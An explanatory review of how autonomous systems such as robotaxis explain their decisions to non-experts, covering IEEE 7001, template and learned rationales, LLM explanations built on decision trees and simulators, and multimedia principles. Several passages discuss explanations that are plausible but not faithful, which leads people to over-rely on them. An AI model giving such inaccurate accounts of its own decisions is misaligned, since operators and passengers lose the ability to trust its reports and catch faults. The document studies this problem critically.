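# Explaining autonomous systems to non-experts in words, and when the words need pictures

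## Who needs an explanation, and what counts as one

Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and programs that operate a computer choose their own actions around people who did not build them. Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make these choices understandable. In some of this work, a model generates a sentence or two in ordinary language to explain to an operator, a passenger or a passer-by what the system is doing and why, often next to a picture marking what the system responded to. Most of these people are non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning, though they may know a great deal about roads, warehouses or aircraft.

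### A robotaxi stops

In an invented example, a robotaxi carrying one passenger down a city street stops in the middle of the block, where there is no crossing or traffic light. Three pedestrians are nearby. A woman with a suitcase stands at the kerb on the right, facing the road. A man is unloading a parked van on the left. A teenager is walking away from the car along the right-hand pavement. The car stopped because of the woman, but nobody at the scene knows that.

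The passenger wants to know whether something has gone wrong and has no driver to ask. A remote operator watching a dozen cars from a control room has received an alert and needs to know whether the car has interpreted the street correctly in order to decide whether to intervene. The woman wants to know whether the car will stay stopped if she crosses.

Real passengers have similar complaints. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had ridden in driverless taxis in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves. Riders described over-cautious driving, gaps in what the service told them and uncertainty about how to respond in an emergency. They hoped future robotaxis would offer explainable feedback and emergency support, among other features. The riders were all between 19 and 29, so the study cannot show how common these wishes are.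 It is still useful because they had ridden in working robotaxis, whereas much earlier research relied on simulators or on cars with a hidden human driver.

### Why nobody can simply read off the reason

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions by itself. Its policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the two usual forms. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, written π(s) = a, where s is the information available to the agent at that moment and a is the action. A stochastic policy gives every available action a probability, written π(a|s). For the robotaxi, s would include camera images, radar readings, a map and the car's own speed, and the policy might put 0.93 on braking to a stop, 0.06 on slowing down and 0.01 on driving on. (The numbers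 are as invented as the case, and a real robotaxi spreads this work over several programs.)

The policy is usually a trained neural network, which passes the observation through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, set the numbers in those layers, and no single number need stand for "woman about to cross". If the policy were a short list of rules, an engineer could explain the stop by looking up the rule that applied, such as stopping when a person is within a metre of the kerb and facing the road. With a network, the engineer could print every multiplication that led to the stop and still not understand the reason for it. In *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022) surveyed 59 studies of agents that learn by trial and error. They point out that the engineers who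 build such a network understand its mathematics but cannot tell, without further analysis, how it will reach a decision.

Somebody therefore has to add a step that produces an explanation, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The explanation, whether a sentence, a chart or a heat map, is separate from the policy and can be wrong about it.

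### Four questions, and two scales of answer

Someone who requests an explanation may be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others.

| Question | An answer in the robotaxi case | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | The car has stopped and is waiting. | Passenger |
| Why? | A woman at the kerb on the right may step out. | Passenger and operator |
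| Why not something else? | Steering around her would put the car in the oncoming lane. | Operator |
| What next? | The car will stay put until she has crossed or stepped back. | The woman |

Existing systems answer different kinds of questions. Among those that Hickling and colleagues review, a planner for supply drones answers "what", "why" and "where" questions, and a tool called PolicyExplainer answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions.

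The difference between "why" and "what next" matters most for people outside the vehicle. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, give the example of a turn signal, which shows other road users that a car is about to turn right but not why. They use "legibility" to mean that an observer can tell what a robot intends by watching it. The woman at the kerb could do very well with legibility alone, because she can be safe without knowing that the car stopped for her, as long as she knows it will not start again.

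Answers also differ in scale. Saulières sorts the literature by whether a method aims to explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. "The car stopped because the woman may step out" explains one action. "The car stops for anyone who stands within a metre of the kerb and faces the road" describes general behaviour, and would help a passenger before the ride begins. Neither can replace the other. The passenger cannot infer from the first what the car does at night or when a dog is at the kerb. The second may not match the network's behaviour, which may have exceptions that nobody has found. Milani and colleagues raise this difficulty about methods that replace a network with a readable imitation, since the original policy may behave differently from the imitation that people read.

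### Mental models, and the difference between true and convincing

A mental model is a person's working idea of how an agent behaves. Researchers test it by asking the person to predict what the agent will do. People form mental models whether or not anyone helps them, so an explanation has to compete with ideas they already hold. Suppose the robotaxi's passenger notices only the man at the van and concludes that the car stops wherever someone is unloading. On the next street the car drives past a delivery van at normal speed, and the passenger, who expected it to stop, is frightened. Hickling and colleagues describe an experiment with the strategy game StarCraft 2 in which participants attributed a program's moves to human motives, such as fear of certain enemies.

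Whether an explanation improves those ideas depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. It is faithful if it names what caused the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. "Stopping for the woman at the kerb" is both if the policy responded to her. If the policy responded to glare from the van's open door instead, the sentence is just as plausible, because she is still standing there, but it is no longer faithful. The passenger relaxes, the operator closes the alert, and nobody reports a fault that might later cause hard braking on a fast road.

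This risk applies especially to rationales, which give reasons the way a person would, whether or not those reasons reflect how the agent computed its decision. One way to produce them is AI rationalization, which trains a model on reasons that people have supplied for an agent's actions. Milani and colleagues warn that such explanations may raise trust, but that this trust is unfounded unless the words are tied to the actual decision process. The practical harm is over-reliance, which means following or trusting a system when it is wrong.

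Highlighting is any visual marking of what the agent responded to, such as a box or an outline around an object. It can also be a saliency map, which is a heat map over the image showing the regions that most affect the policy's output. Suppose the robotaxi's screen shows the words "Stopping for a pedestrian". The sentence is faithful, but the passenger cannot tell which of three people it refers to. A box around the woman shows that it refers to her. Linking a phrase to the object or region it refers to is called grounding. The box does not make the sentence true, because a designer could also draw it around the woman in the version where the glare stopped the car.

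### The audiences in IEEE 7001

Engineers have tried to specify who should receive which information. IEEE (2022), the international engineering association, published standard 7001-2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001* and believe it is the first standard on the subject. The draft names five audiences: users, the general public including bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5, so a system can score high for investigators and low for users.

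The robotaxi's passenger and its remote operator both count as users, a broad category. In *AI Watch*, a European Commission analysis of a later draft, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) note that the draft distinguishes among lay users, experts in the field of application, and technical experts. The passenger is a lay user, while the operator is closer to an expert in the field but not an expert in machine learning.

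For users, the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the need as a "simple, straightforward way to understand what the system is doing and why". Winfield and colleagues set out the draft's levels as they apply to robots:

- Level 1 is a user manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances.
- Level 2 presents that material as an interactive visualisation or simulation.
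- Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" in displayed or spoken text.
- Level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if…?"

The draft does not define level 5 for users. A designer may skip levels, and in some cases should. In a worked example, a fictional maker of hospital cleaning robots stops at level 2 because its robot has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. A robotaxi can surprise its passenger in far more ways, so the case for level 3 is much stronger.

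The draft standard provides less for bystanders than for users. A system must be recognisable as a machine and identify itself at the start of an interaction, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it records. Zhu and colleagues object that the standard gives users explanations while its provisions for the general public concern data privacy exclusively. "Exclusively" is too strong, since the fictional cleaning robot's lights and sounds also indicate to the public what it is doing, but the imbalance is real. Under these rules the woman at the kerb, who has the most to lose if the car moves off, can learn that it is a machine and that it is filming her. She has no "why" function, and nothing in the levels Winfield and colleagues describe clearly requires the car to signal to her whether it will wait.

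The standard is also limited in what it can check. Its draft defines transparency as honest information "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", which comes close to requiring faithful explanations. But the test for each level is whether the required feature is demonstrably present. Soler Garrido and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet assess the highest levels systematically, and cite natural-language explanations as an example. According to its description in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the standard also contains no guidance on how to build such features.

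### How much time, and how much knowledge

Hickling and colleagues give two reasons why two people in the same category may still need different explanations. First, agents of this kind make a new decision at every time step, so an explanation has to arrive promptly to be useful. Second, people bring different knowledge. An operator watching a production line knows more about the system than a member of the public in a self-driving car.

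In the invented case, the passenger has a few seconds of attention and little background, so one short sentence is suitable. The operator may have half a minute, knows the car's usual failures and can make sense of a map or a sensor view. The woman has a second or two, no screen and no chance to ask later. Explanations given after the event serve operators, developers and courts, as Zhu and colleagues observe, but they don't reach people who meet a robot once on a pavement. Explanations given during the event reach those people only under good conditions. Headphones or noise from a building site can make speech inaudible, darkness or poor eyesight can make a display unreadable, and some passers-by do not speak the language.

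Speed also limits what a designer can compute. In a ship-docking study that Hickling and colleagues review, LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring how much each input mattered, were too slow for real-time use. A simpler tree-shaped approximation of the policy was fast enough. SHAP was better than LIME for analysis afterwards. A passenger and an accident investigator may therefore get explanations of the same stop from different methods, and the explanations may not entirely agree.

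### Three claims about words

The case for explaining agents in ordinary language rests on three claims, which do not stand or fall together.

Winfield and colleagues caution against assuming that an explanation should be written or spoken, since a diagram can sometimes work better. The idea that words suit non-experts is intuitive, and PolicyExplainer uses text because its designers thought it the best way to reach an operator unfamiliar with machine learning. That was the designers' judgement, and Hickling and colleagues found that only a few of the 59 studies they reviewed tested explanations on a group of people.

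A good explanation doesn't always need an advanced language model. A programmer can store the sentence "Stopping for a pedestrian" and display it whenever the car brakes for a person. Milani and colleagues find that such templates are typically clearer than free-form text, although their format is fixed. A language model may be useful when a passenger asks a follow-up question that the templates don't cover. However, fluent wording makes an answer more plausible without making it more faithful to how the car made its decision.

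The last claim is that words often need highlighting. This might be true because "the pedestrian" is ambiguous when three pedestrians are in view. There is also some support from an experiment described by Hickling and colleagues, in which 124 people without relevant training needed two kinds of explanation together to understand an agent. Both kinds were graphical, a saliency map and a bar chart of expected rewards, so the result favours combining explanations but does not show that text needs a picture. For some people a picture cannot help. The blind and low-vision passengers in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) wanted automated vehicles to give explanations, both on request and unprompted, without overloading them with information. If a passenger cannot see the box on the screen, the sentence has to include the location, as in "a woman at the kerb on the right".

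## How explanations in words are generated

To explain an agent's decision, a program has to find out something about the decision and then put it into a sentence that a non-expert can read. The wording has improved a lot since 2017, as researchers moved from stored phrases to small translation networks and then to large language models, which learn to write from large amounts of text. Methods for finding the reason behind a decision have improved more slowly, and good wording can make this hard to notice.

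### Templates and the growing sentence

The simplest way to generate an explanation is to fill gaps in a prewritten sentence with facts. Hayes and Shah (2017) used this idea in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* to let robots describe their policies and answer questions from the people working with them. Their system handled both hand-written control rules and policies learned by trial and error, and was meant partly to help non-experts diagnose faults.

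A programmer first lists predicates, which are statements that are true or false in any state. The system collects the states in which the agent takes a certain action, records whether each predicate is true or false in each one, and searches for the shortest logical condition that fits those states and no others. It then replaces each predicate in the condition with a stored phrase.

Take the invented robotaxi and three predicates: K, the nearest person is at the kerb; F, that person is facing the road; D, it is dark. Three predicates allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Suppose the car's logs show that it stops in three of them:

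| At the kerb (K) | Facing the road (F) | Dark (D) |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | false |
| true | true | true |
| true | false | true |

Written in full, the condition for stopping is (K and F and not D) or (K and F and D) or (K and not F and D), with nine mentions of a predicate. The top two rows differ only in whether it is dark, so darkness makes no difference there and they merge into (K and F). The bottom two differ only in whether the person faces the road, so they merge into (K and D). The result, (K and F) or (K and D), has four mentions. The template turns it into "The car stops when the nearest person is at the kerb and facing the road, or when the nearest person is at the kerb and it is dark." To explain a single stop in daylight, the system can leave out the part about darkness.

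This is readable because the example is small. Each new predicate doubles the number of combinations, and if a policy has many exceptions, few of them merge. In the worst case, half the combinations lead to a stop and no two can merge, so n predicates leave 2ⁿ⁻¹ alternatives with n conditions each. Three predicates then leave 4 alternatives, five leave 16 and ten leave 512. No sensible driving policy is this irregular, but even six or seven alternatives are useless to a passenger with a few seconds to spare.

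The list of predicates also limits which reasons the system can give. If the car braked because of glare from the van's door, but the programmer never thought to include glare, the system will probably give the woman at the kerb as the reason. However, an engineer can read every sentence pattern before the car goes on the road, which is not possible with later methods.

### Rationales learned from people

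In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) took a different approach, AI rationalization, in which the explanation need not reflect the agent's computation. They argue that people often aren't conscious of why they acted, but that the plausible reasons they make up when pressed still give the listener some insight. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because one person's made-up reason informs another through their similar goals and habits, and an agent that learned by trial and error may share none of these.

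The researchers used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic and then a river on floating logs. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud and matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 explained moves. The researchers used these to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any situation in the game, so they would know the correct answer in every case.

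They then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation at the time, to translate from the game into English. The encoder reads the state before the move, the move itself and the state after it as a string of symbols, and compresses them into a list of numbers. The decoder turns that list into a sentence one word at a time. A mechanism called attention lets it give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. On examples not used in training, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was. Always picking the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. But the rules describe what a player would say, so even with a perfect score we would not know how the agent chose its move.

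In a second test, 53 people watched three robots cross a redrawn Frogger board to fetch food. The robots moved identically, but one gave rationales, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the rationales and least satisfied with the numbers. One participant wrote that the robot "felt like a friend", while another complained that it "talks too much". Neither of the other robots gave any reason in words, so the result shows that people prefer getting a reason to getting none, but not that they understood the robot.

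Two years later, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar's sentences with real speech. Their version of the game paused for ten seconds after every move, switched on the microphone and transcribed the player's reason, which the player could correct. Sixty people supplied more than 2,000 explained moves. The researchers trained two versions of the network on them:

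- The focused-view version received only a window of 7 × 7 squares around the frog, and tended to give short reasons about nearby objects.
- The complete-view version received the whole board, with a fifth of the squares blanked out at random during training, and gave longer reasons that mentioned plans.

When the frog moved right, for example, the focused-view network generated a rationale about cars to the left and in front. The complete-view network generated one about the frog wanting to be "more centered" to have more time to react. It also learned mistakes from its data. In one of its rationales, the frog will jump if "the law goes to the right of the screen", where "law" is evidently a bad transcription of "log".

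A group of 128 people rated three rationales for each of five moves: the network's, a random remark from the collected speech, and the remark that three researchers had agreed was the best human explanation. The network's rationales scored higher than the random remarks and lower than the best human ones on all four scales, which covered confidence in the agent, human-likeness, justification and understandability. A separate group of 65 compared the two styles directly, and 48 had more confidence in the agent with the complete view and 15 with the focused view. Most also preferred the complete view from a companion robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

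Participants favoured the longer rationales largely because these seemed to come from an agent that planned ahead. Yet Ehsan and colleagues had found that a simple learning agent plays Frogger well when its input is only a small window of the board. A complete-view rationale for such an agent could mention a log that the agent never observed. In the rating studies, the moves came from human players rather than an agent. The ratings are therefore evidence only about plausibility, since a network can learn to write like a planner without planning. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend adding a more technical explanation or a visualisation when someone needs to know how the agent decided.

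### A decision tree in the prompt

Rationalization also needed a new collection of human speech for every task. A large language model doesn't need one, because it already writes fluent English and can learn the form of an explanation from a few examples. But it has no information about the particular agent, so someone has to supply that.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, do this with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent. Their surrogate is a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The method works from recordings of what the agent observed and did, so it needs no access to the agent's network.

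1. The researchers train the tree to choose the same actions as the agent. They do this once per agent.
2. For the state in question, a program follows the tree from top to bottom and notes each question and answer along the way. This list is the decision path.
3. The program turns the path into text and inserts it into a prompt, together with a description of the environment, a note on what the path means, a few worked examples and the action to explain. The language model then writes the explanation.

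A longer account by the same group, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, gives the training objective, which in simplified notation is

π̂ = arg min E[L(s, a, π)].

Here π ranges over the permitted decision trees, s and a are the states the agent meets and the actions it takes there, and L is a penalty for choosing a different action. The chosen tree π̂ has the lowest average penalty. A tree trained only on the agent's recordings would be fragile, because one early mistake could lead it into states the agent never visited. The researchers therefore use DAgger, an algorithm that lets the tree act for itself and adds the states it reaches to the training data.

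Their main test is a search-and-rescue game on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of whom are under the rubble. Suppose the engineer moves east, towards both an unexplored room and some rubble. If the decision path contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble. If the path contains questions about rubble, the better inference is that the engineer is going to clear it.

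Language models sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts. In 30 explanations by GPT-4, the 2023 study found significantly fewer hallucinations when the prompt contained the decision path than when it contained five sample moves or no information on the agent's behaviour. Sample moves sometimes led to more hallucinations than no information. Without information on the agent's behaviour, the model made more cautious claims, which were less useful but also less often wrong.

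In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people by asking 29 university students to predict the agent's next move before and after reading one. The explanations came from a language model given the decision path, a language model given sample moves, a plain template version of the path, or a human expert. With the language model's path-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times those with no explanation, 14 times those with the sample-moves explanations and 18 times those with the template. The odds did not differ significantly between the language model's path-based explanations and the expert's, although with 29 people a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

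The path-based text beat no explanation by a factor of 4 and the other two texts by factors of 14 and 18, so students probably predicted worse with those two texts than with no explanation, though the researchers did not test this directly. The template's failure is more surprising because it contained the same decision path as the path-based text. This suggests that accurate conditions can also mislead people when they are in an unhelpful order.

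Students were poor judges of what had helped them. They liked the sample-moves text about as much as the path-based text, despite predicting far worse with it. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of some other agent. When the researchers asked them to mark invented or illogical content, their marks were not significantly related to where the inventions were. So a company can't count on passengers to catch false sentences.

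Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the method. A decision tree needs structured facts such as "rubble in room 4", so it cannot work directly from camera images. There is also no guarantee that the tree reflects how the agent really decided, which is true of any readable imitation of a network. They reply that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful, since people also get by with rough ideas of why other people and pets behave as they do. That is a fair defence for a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next, but it does not help an operator looking for a fault, who is most interested in the cases where the agent departs from the tree. The agents in the tests followed programmed strategies, which let the researchers check explanations against the truth but are probably easier to imitate than a large network.

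### Questions to a simulator

A surrogate finds conditions that accompany an action but may not cause it. If a parked van happened to be in view at most of the stops, the tree might include a test for the van. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, address this problem with counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Their system, AXIS, connects a language model to a driving simulator that can rerun the agent's policy.

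When a user asks about a vehicle, the language model receives a text description of what each vehicle did. Phrases such as "slow down" or "change lanes" replace long strings of steering and acceleration values. The model can then send the simulator four kinds of query: *remove* deletes a vehicle, *add* inserts one, *whatif* makes a vehicle act differently at a given moment, and *what* retrieves a vehicle's state or action. The simulator runs the altered scene, lets the other vehicles react, and returns the outcome as text. The language model drafts an explanation and may send another query, for up to ten rounds, before it writes the final answer.

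In one scenario, the user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane just as vehicle 1 was merging into its path. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, had the simulator prevent the merge, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane. Deleting vehicle 1 also removed the need to change lanes. These two small experiments support the explanation "vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid vehicle 1" better than any template, rationale or decision path can.

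The evaluation covered 10 scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation against an expert's account and then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from four options. The table compares each model's explanations with and without the simulator.

| Model writing the explanation | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
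|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the judge's accuracy in predicting the next action fell for three. Most of the differences in prediction are hard to interpret, because each percentage has a standard error of about ten points. One exception is that the judge predicted the next action 53% of the time with no explanation, but only 27% of the time with Llama's unaided explanation. As with the students in the rescue game, a bad explanation seems to have been worse than no explanation.

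The scores probably overstate how well AXIS would perform in use, because Gyevnár and colleagues report the best-scoring round for each explanation, and a deployed system could not identify that round. No people took part, so it is unclear how well the scores match human opinion. On a separate scale for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness, the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, though people might not mind the omission.

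A simulator can also test only the causes it represents. An engineer could get strong evidence of whether the woman at the kerb made the robotaxi stop by deleting her and running the car's policy again. But the AXIS simulator describes a vehicle by numbers such as position, speed and bearing, and it cannot simulate glare from a van door. The models usually sent queries for about five rounds, each with its own simulation, so this kind of explanation seems better suited to an operator or an accident investigator than to a passenger who has just felt the car brake.

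### When the car speaks unprompted

Passengers may not know what to ask, or may be too alarmed to ask. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) use a language model to determine when to give an explanation. Their simulated taxi runs on a city road with one lane in each direction. A policy learned by trial and error takes in eight numbers, including the passenger's request, the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the distances to the next traffic light and the nearest pedestrian. It then selects one of seven speed changes, ranging from a decrease of 3 metres per second to an increase of 3.

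Three language-model modules, all using GPT-4.1-mini, work alongside this policy. One turns the passenger's words into a request to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop, and asks the passenger to confirm it. Another compares the car's action with the request and decides whether the two conflict for a safety reason. If they do, the last module writes a one- or two-sentence explanation. A passenger who asked to go fast might hear, "I'm slowing down slightly because we're approaching a traffic light just ahead."

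The system's main contribution is its sensible rule of speaking only when the car departs from the passenger's wishes. The system still explained some trivial speed changes, and the researchers thought these explanations added little. The module that interprets requests got 32 of 33 right, but it mistook the other one, a request to stop, for a request for comfort.

The sentences themselves have a weaker basis, because the writing module receives only the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings, and nothing from inside the network. Its instructions are to give "the most safety-relevant nearby reason", so it will look for a safety reason even if the car slowed because of a quirk in the policy. The summary also leaves out everything more than 50 metres away, so if the car began to brake for a light at 60 metres, the module would have to cite something closer.

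In one published example, the car accelerates and the module generates a questionable explanation: "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". The road has a single lane each way and the car cannot steer into another lane, so "merge" is at best a loose description of catching up with the vehicle in front. Braoui and colleagues present the example as a representative success, but they tested no passengers, so we don't know whether a rider would have noticed the problem.

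Their training method also raises the question of what would count as a faithful explanation. To teach the policy where to stop, the researchers put an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light turned yellow or red or a pedestrian appeared. The policy learned to stop as though it were queuing behind another car. "There is an imaginary car at the line" may be closer to the computation, but a passenger needs to hear "the light is red", which is also true because the light is why the imaginary car was there. An explanation can be faithful without repeating the internal representation, provided someone knows how the two correspond.

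### Models that drive and explain

In all these systems, one program acts and another explains. A vision-language model, a language model that also takes images or video as input, can do both. Some of these models only describe a driving video, while others also produce the driving plan. For example, LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, and the Alpamayo models, from the chip maker NVIDIA, generate both text and a path for the car to follow.

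With this design, nobody has to write predicates or summarise the scene in eight numbers, because the explanation is generated from the same camera images as the driving plan. The explanation could in principle mention the glare, but it might not, even if the glare affected the driving, since the text and the plan are separate outputs of the network and can depend on different parts of it. If the model writes the explanation after choosing the action, the text may be a rationale in the Frogger sense. If it writes the text first and uses it as an input to the plan, the stated reason can affect the driving, though it may not.

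The training data matter as much as the order. RAG-Driver, a model that retrieves similar past cases to help it explain a new one, was trained on BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with written explanations. Annotators wrote the explanations after watching the videos of other people driving. They had no access to the drivers' thoughts or to a network's computation, so a model that imitates them learns to say what a competent observer would say.

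Braoui and colleagues list several research systems of this type and find that delays are a recurring problem. DiLu, which adds a memory of earlier situations to a language model's reasoning, was slow and sometimes invented things. SimLingo and X-Driver control a car continuously, but their developers had validated them only in simulation, and both had trouble running in real time. A late explanation is merely annoying unless the driving plan has to wait for the text, in which case the delay can be dangerous. This gives engineers a reason to keep the text short or to produce it separately.

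### What a better language model adds

Fluency is the most visible gain but perhaps the least important for driving. Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Blocks*, analysed 16,392 explanations from BDD-X and found that people write them simply. The explanations averaged 13.8 words, and most followed a few patterns, typically the car, a verb, an optional direction or object and an optional cause, as in "The car stops at the red light." The researchers conclude that a small stock of templates could produce human-like explanations that engineers could check. They did not test such explanations on users.

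A template system must decide what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a pattern. The results from Zadeh and colleagues also show that this would be difficult when several things are happening at once, because even people disagree about which one is the reason. They defined 32 kinds of situation, such as following another vehicle or yielding to a pedestrian, and had a group of language models sort the explanations into them. The models matched 91% of the labels on which two human annotators had independently agreed, but 60% of those the annotators had settled on after first disagreeing.

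This makes the model's choice of what to mention a more substantial contribution than its fluency. In the first study by Zhang and colleagues, in 2023, 32 participants preferred the language model's text to a template version of the same decision path. The template listed conditions such as "not in room", while the model tended to mention the same features as a human expert. Some of these features also appeared in the prompt's examples, which may have influenced the model's choice. In 2025, participants again preferred the model's text to the template, but they also clearly preferred the human expert's explanations to the model's, which they had not done in 2023.

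Selection can go wrong, though, because a language model learns from human writing which details people consider relevant, and these may not be the details that influenced the policy. An explanation might mention a woman at the kerb and leave out a patch of glare, even if the glare influenced the policy more.

Templates handle follow-up questions badly, and these questions seem to matter most when the agent does something odd. In a small trial by Zhang and colleagues, five people could chat with the model about four situations each. They mostly found this unnecessary when the agent behaved as they expected, but it helped when the agent explored every room before rescuing anyone. People asked why the agent had disregarded some feature, or what it would have done if something had been different.

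The second kind of question goes beyond the model's prompt, because a decision path records only one route through the tree and a different situation might follow another branch. The 2025 results show how little a path can cover. When an agent that cleared rubble and treated victims on sight was about to complete its current goal, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in 40% of cases when given the path, and in 75% when given sample moves. A chat system can still produce a confident answer to "what if the man had been at the kerb instead?" To answer reliably, it would have to run the tree, or better the policy itself, on the new situation, as AXIS does.

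Of everything a language model adds to an explanation, background knowledge has the most mixed effects. It lets the model explain that clearing rubble may uncover a victim without anyone having to program that in. But Zhang and colleagues also tested moves that fitted two strategies equally well, exploring first or rescuing at once. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of 20 cases if given the decision path, but in none if given sample moves or no information about the agent's behaviour. Without the path, it described the agent as rescuing, or at least never as exploring, because rescuing is what one would expect in a rescue mission.

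Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 and would probably invent fewer facts, but they would not necessarily do better on the robotaxi. If any of them is given the report "the car stopped; a woman with a suitcase is at the kerb, facing the road", the sensible explanation is that the car stopped for the woman. The report is the same whether the policy responded to her or to the glare, so the explanation is too. A more capable model might add that it is guessing, ask for the camera image, or, if it has been given access to the policy, request another run with the woman removed.

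## What pictures add to words, and how highlighting works

If the robotaxi's screen shows only "Yielding to a pedestrian", the passenger cannot tell that the sentence refers to the woman with the suitcase. A designer could add words or a picture, and the better choice depends partly on what the passenger is doing.

Sentences are good at expressing causes, goals and alternatives. "The car is waiting because she may step out, and going around her would mean entering the oncoming lane" expresses all three, which a drawing of the street could not do without labels. Pictures are good at showing where something is, how far it extends and which of several similar objects the designer means.

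### The same information with less effort

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) explains why a picture can help even when it adds no information. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A paragraph and a diagram can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

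A diagram can make facts easier to find than text does because it groups them by location. Text presents facts in sequence, so a reader looking for one may have to go through the whole list. If a robotaxi's screen listed the distance, direction and posture of each pedestrian, the passenger would have to read the list, remember it and match each entry to a person outside. A picture of the street would spare the passenger this work by showing each pedestrian's details in place.

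In the problems Larkin and Simon worked through, diagrams mostly made it easier to find facts and recognise patterns. They did not shorten the reasoning. One geometry proof, for example, took the same four inferences with or without a diagram. By analogy, a picture should help the passenger find the woman, but not work out why she matters.

Larkin and Simon add that diagrams help only people who know how to read them. Physics students who have not learned to draw conclusions from a force diagram find it largely useless. This matters more for some kinds of highlighting than others. Almost anyone can understand an outline around a person, but a passenger could easily think the red area of a heat map marks danger, when it shows influence on the policy's output.

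Information theory gives a rough measure of what the sentence leaves open. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a choice among n equally likely candidates takes log₂ n bits. With three equally likely pedestrians, "Yielding to a pedestrian" leaves

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits

unresolved. One outline removes all of it, but so do the words "the woman on the right". The outline's advantage is therefore speed, and it grows with the crowd. With twelve people at a crossing the sentence leaves about 3.6 bits, and the phrase needed to pick one out becomes something like "the second man from the left, behind the cyclist".

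The advantage shrinks if the passenger already has a good idea of the reason. Someone who thinks the woman is the reason with 80% probability, and gives the other two 10% each, has only about 0.9 bits of uncertainty left. With one pedestrian in view there is no such uncertainty, and the outline can at most confirm that the car has detected the person.

### Where to put the words and the picture

*The Past, Present, and Future of the Cognitive Theory of Multimedia Learning* (Mayer, 2024) summarises about 200 experimental comparisons by Mayer's group on lessons that combine words and graphics. The theory is that people process words and images in separate channels, each of which can handle only a few items at once, and that learning depends on connecting the two. The table gives the principles most relevant to highlighting. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, so 1.00 is large and 0.10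 is close to zero.

| Principle | Finding in lessons | Effect size (tests) | Possible use in the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | Words with pictures work better than words alone | 1.35 (13) | Show the street as well as the sentence |
| Temporal contiguity | Matching words and pictures work better together than one after the other | 1.31 (8) | Draw the outline as the sentence begins |
| Spatial contiguity | They work better close together than far apart | 0.82 (9) | Put the label beside the outline |
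| Signalling | Cues that highlight the essential material help | 0.69 (16) | Outline the woman, not every object |
| Modality | Graphics work better with speech than with on-screen text | 1.00 (19) | Speak the sentence |
| Redundancy | Printing the spoken words as well does not help in a fast lesson | 0.10 (12) | Leave out the caption |

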